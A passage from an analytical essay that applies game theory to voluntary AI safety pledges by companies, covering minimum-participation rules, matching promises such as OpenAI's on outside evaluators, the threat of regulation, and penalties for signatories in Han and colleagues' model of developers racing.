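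Other research also suggests that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on the agreement. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the usual view too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific an agreement is. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears in the first trade agreement a group of states makes but not in later ones. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also considers duration, contrasting narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that are short-lived.

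The EU's code varies its duties by company more than any other AI pledge. Its safety chapter applies to few companies, so the code can include small developers without weakening that chapter for OpenAI or Google. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend addressing each promise to particular companies or to one layer of the AI supply chain.

Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a single agreement for all states wastes incentives, because it offers them the same terms however hard each finds it to comply, but that tailoring a separate agreement to each state multiplies the work of negotiating. The EU had time for a long drafting process with independent experts, but the organisers of a summit may have only a few months.

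Assigning members different duties suits some promises better than others. It works for shared research. But where safety depends on the weakest member, as with refusing dangerous requests, the members with capable models all need to meet a common minimum, which brings back the trade-off between broad membership and demanding commitments.

### Minimum participation and matching promises

Under a minimum-participation rule, a pledge takes effect only when enough companies have joined. In the earlier model of 20 companies, acting costs a company 1 and gives every company a benefit of 0.3, and a stable agreement had only four active members. If a pledge instead takes effect only with twelve active members, each of them gains 12 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.6. If one leaves, the others stop too, and the company that left gets nothing instead of 2.6. The 20 companies together gain 60, compared with 20 when only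 four act.

The weakness of the rule is what happens after one company leaves.

| | All twelve act | One leaves and the others stop | One leaves and the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the company that leaves | 2.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gain to each of the other eleven | 2.6 | 0 | 2.3 |

The eleven remaining companies would each gain 2.3 by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so their threat to stop is not credible. A company that realises this will leave. The same reasoning applies to each further departure until only four companies remain.

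A deposit could solve this problem. A company gains 3.3 − 2.6 = 0.7 by leaving if the others carry on, so a company that would forfeit more than 0.7 has no reason to leave, whatever the others do. Somebody would have to hold the money and decide whether a company had broken its promise. A court could enforce such a contract, but a contract that slowed the release of products might conflict with antitrust law.

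Choosing the threshold is also difficult. With a threshold of 20, each company would gain 5, but a single refusal would stop the pledge from taking effect. With a threshold of 12, the pledge would still take effect if eight companies refused, and every company would rather be one of those eight, since each company that refused would gain 3.6. Companies may not bother to sign if few of them expect the pledge to reach its threshold.

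Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, study such rules for competing firms. They find that when a voluntary agreement benefits both signatories and outsiders, but signatories more, it can hold only with a minimum-participation rule. Adding a minimum effort for each member, rather than letting firms choose their own, may improve welfare and even the industry's profits. These results are theoretical, and none of the AI pledges in the table appears to have such a rule, so there is no delivery record to test them against.

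A matching promise works on a smaller scale. One company says it will act if certain others do. In the 20-company model, a company that acts alone loses 0.7. If three others will act only when it does, its decision produces four contributions instead of one, and it gains 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. With two others matching, it would still lose 0.1.

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators is the clearest AI example. Two companies would not be enough in this model, so admitting evaluators is presumably less of a burden than it is in the model, or brings these companies private benefits such as public trust. A company can also check fairly easily whether a rival has admitted evaluators. Slower research is harder to check, so a matching promise to slow down is harder to trust.

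One of Anthropic's conditional promises to delay models no longer applies if a single close competitor lacks strong safeguards. If the condition required only most competitors to have them, the promise would still apply when one refused, but Anthropic could lose business to that company. Making a promise conditional on competitors matching it therefore works best when the promise's value doesn't depend on everyone keeping it.

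### The threat of law

A company may accept a voluntary cost to avoid a larger compulsory one. Suppose an industry expects a 50% chance of a rule that would cost it 10. The expected cost is 5, so the industry should accept any voluntary programme that prevents the rule and costs less than 5. If the chance rises to 80%, it should accept a cost of up to 8.

Segerson and Miceli analysed this kind of bargain in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model of a regulator and one firm, an agreement that benefits both always exists, and the more likely a law is, the more the firm generally agrees to cut pollution. If a law is likely enough, the cut may reach the best level for society. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

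If ten equal companies share a programme that costs 4, each pays 0.4. A company that leaves saves its 0.4 if the others still prevent the rule. If the programme would fail without it, leaving means a 50% chance of paying 1, an expected cost of 0.5, so it does better to stay. As with minimum participation, a company has a reason to contribute when it believes the outcome depends on its contribution.

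*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows how uneven the result can be. Two identical firms each emit 10 units, and the government wants to reduce the total from 20 to 16. If the firms don't make this cut voluntarily, the government will tax them $4 per unit. The table gives firm 1's profit and then firm 2's, in dollars.

| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
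| **Firm 1 takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 earns 84 by making the whole cut and 64 by paying the tax, so it makes the cut. Firm 2 then earns 100 and has no reason to help. The industry meets the target, but one of two identical firms does all the work. Sharing the cut would have cost less, leaving the firms a combined profit of 192 instead of 184. An AI pledge could likewise achieve its aim with only a few companies doing the work, even if all the companies were equal in size and ability.

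A more demanding target weakens this arrangement. If the government wants total emissions of 12 units, a firm that makes the whole cut earns 36, the same as it would earn under the tax needed to reach that target, so it no longer has a clear reason to make the other firm's share of the cut. A threat of law may therefore get a core group of companies to fulfill a modest promise alone, but a more demanding promise requires more companies to contribute.

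Industries can also lobby to make a law less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) treats the chance of a law as dependent on lobbying. If the industry in the first example could reduce the chance of the rule from 50% to 20% by spending 1 on lobbying, its expected cost from the rule would drop to 2. It would then accept a voluntary cost of at most 2, so it would pay at most 3 in total, including the lobbying, instead of 5.

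Evidence from real programmes only partly supports the idea that the threat of law makes voluntary commitments work. Dawson and Segerson report that the threat of a carbon tax prompted agreements in Germany's energy sector, and that the threat of a packaging tax did the same in Norway. This suggests that threats get industries to sign agreements, but doesn't show that the agreements reduced pollution. In the Climate Challenge programme, apparently only the early joiners, which faced the most political pressure, emitted less.

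The evidence on AI companies comes from comparing a few pledges. Companies that signed the elections pledge answered a US senator more readily, which fits the theory. The US government later rescinded the executive order on AI that followed the 2023 White House commitments, though Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments themselves. After that, signatories had less reason to fear that neglecting the commitments would lead to a rule. Binding laws in the EU and California have so far not visibly increased the number of companies with public frameworks.

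### Penalties for signatories that break their promises

Even without a law, breaking a public promise can have serious consequences for a company. After the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that companies could violate their commitments without serious repercussions. A reader who had studied pledges in other industries replied that this was too simple. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators, and it may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dissolve established teams and procedures.

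California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests the legal risk is real. But Wildeford gives an example of a company withdrawing a promise with few apparent consequences. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It officially dropped that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a pledge with a definite penalty. Two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety precautions and moves at speed 1. A developer that skips them saves the cost and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the paper's main example, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The average payoffs per round below are calculated from the paper's formulas and assume a 60% risk of disaster.

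| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if both were careful. At these speeds, this dilemma arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. At higher risks, developers choose to be careful without a pledge.

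Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a signatory then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution penalizes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but it can't exploit a careful rival, because a developer willing to commit will cut corners if the other refuses.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy does best. A penalty of 1 reduced a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a careful rival. When imposing that penalty slowed the punisher by only 0.3, developers that signed, kept their promise and punished cheats came to dominate in much of the range where the dilemma arises. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some nominal members in the strict sense survived, meaning developers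 that signed and then cheated. Leaving punishment to an institution gave similar results and removed the temptation for honest signatories to let others do the punishing.

Han and colleagues also compare this arrangement with penalties for every developer that cuts corners, whether or not it signed. Universal penalties made developers careful even at low risks, which the researchers consider over-regulation. At a 20% risk, for example, two developers that cut corners get an average payoff of 62 each, compared with 51 if both are careful. But these payoffs include only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, a 20% risk could easily be unacceptable, and the freedom not to sign would look much less attractive.

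Several other assumptions favour the pledge. Developers can see whether a partner has cheated, and the penalty is large enough to decide the race. The main analysis has only two developers. Earlier work by the same researchers found broadly similar dynamics with more developers, except that the range where they choose safety unprompted disappears as their number grows. The results come from simulations, with no data on what AI companies do.

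Han and colleagues stress that the commitments they model are closer to enforceable law than to ordinary voluntary standards, so their model offers little support for a pledge like Seoul's, whose signatories face no set penalty. The EU's code is closer to what they model, because an institution can inspect signatories and fine them. But the AI Act also binds companies that refuse to sign, so the code can't show whether penalties for signatories alone would be enough.
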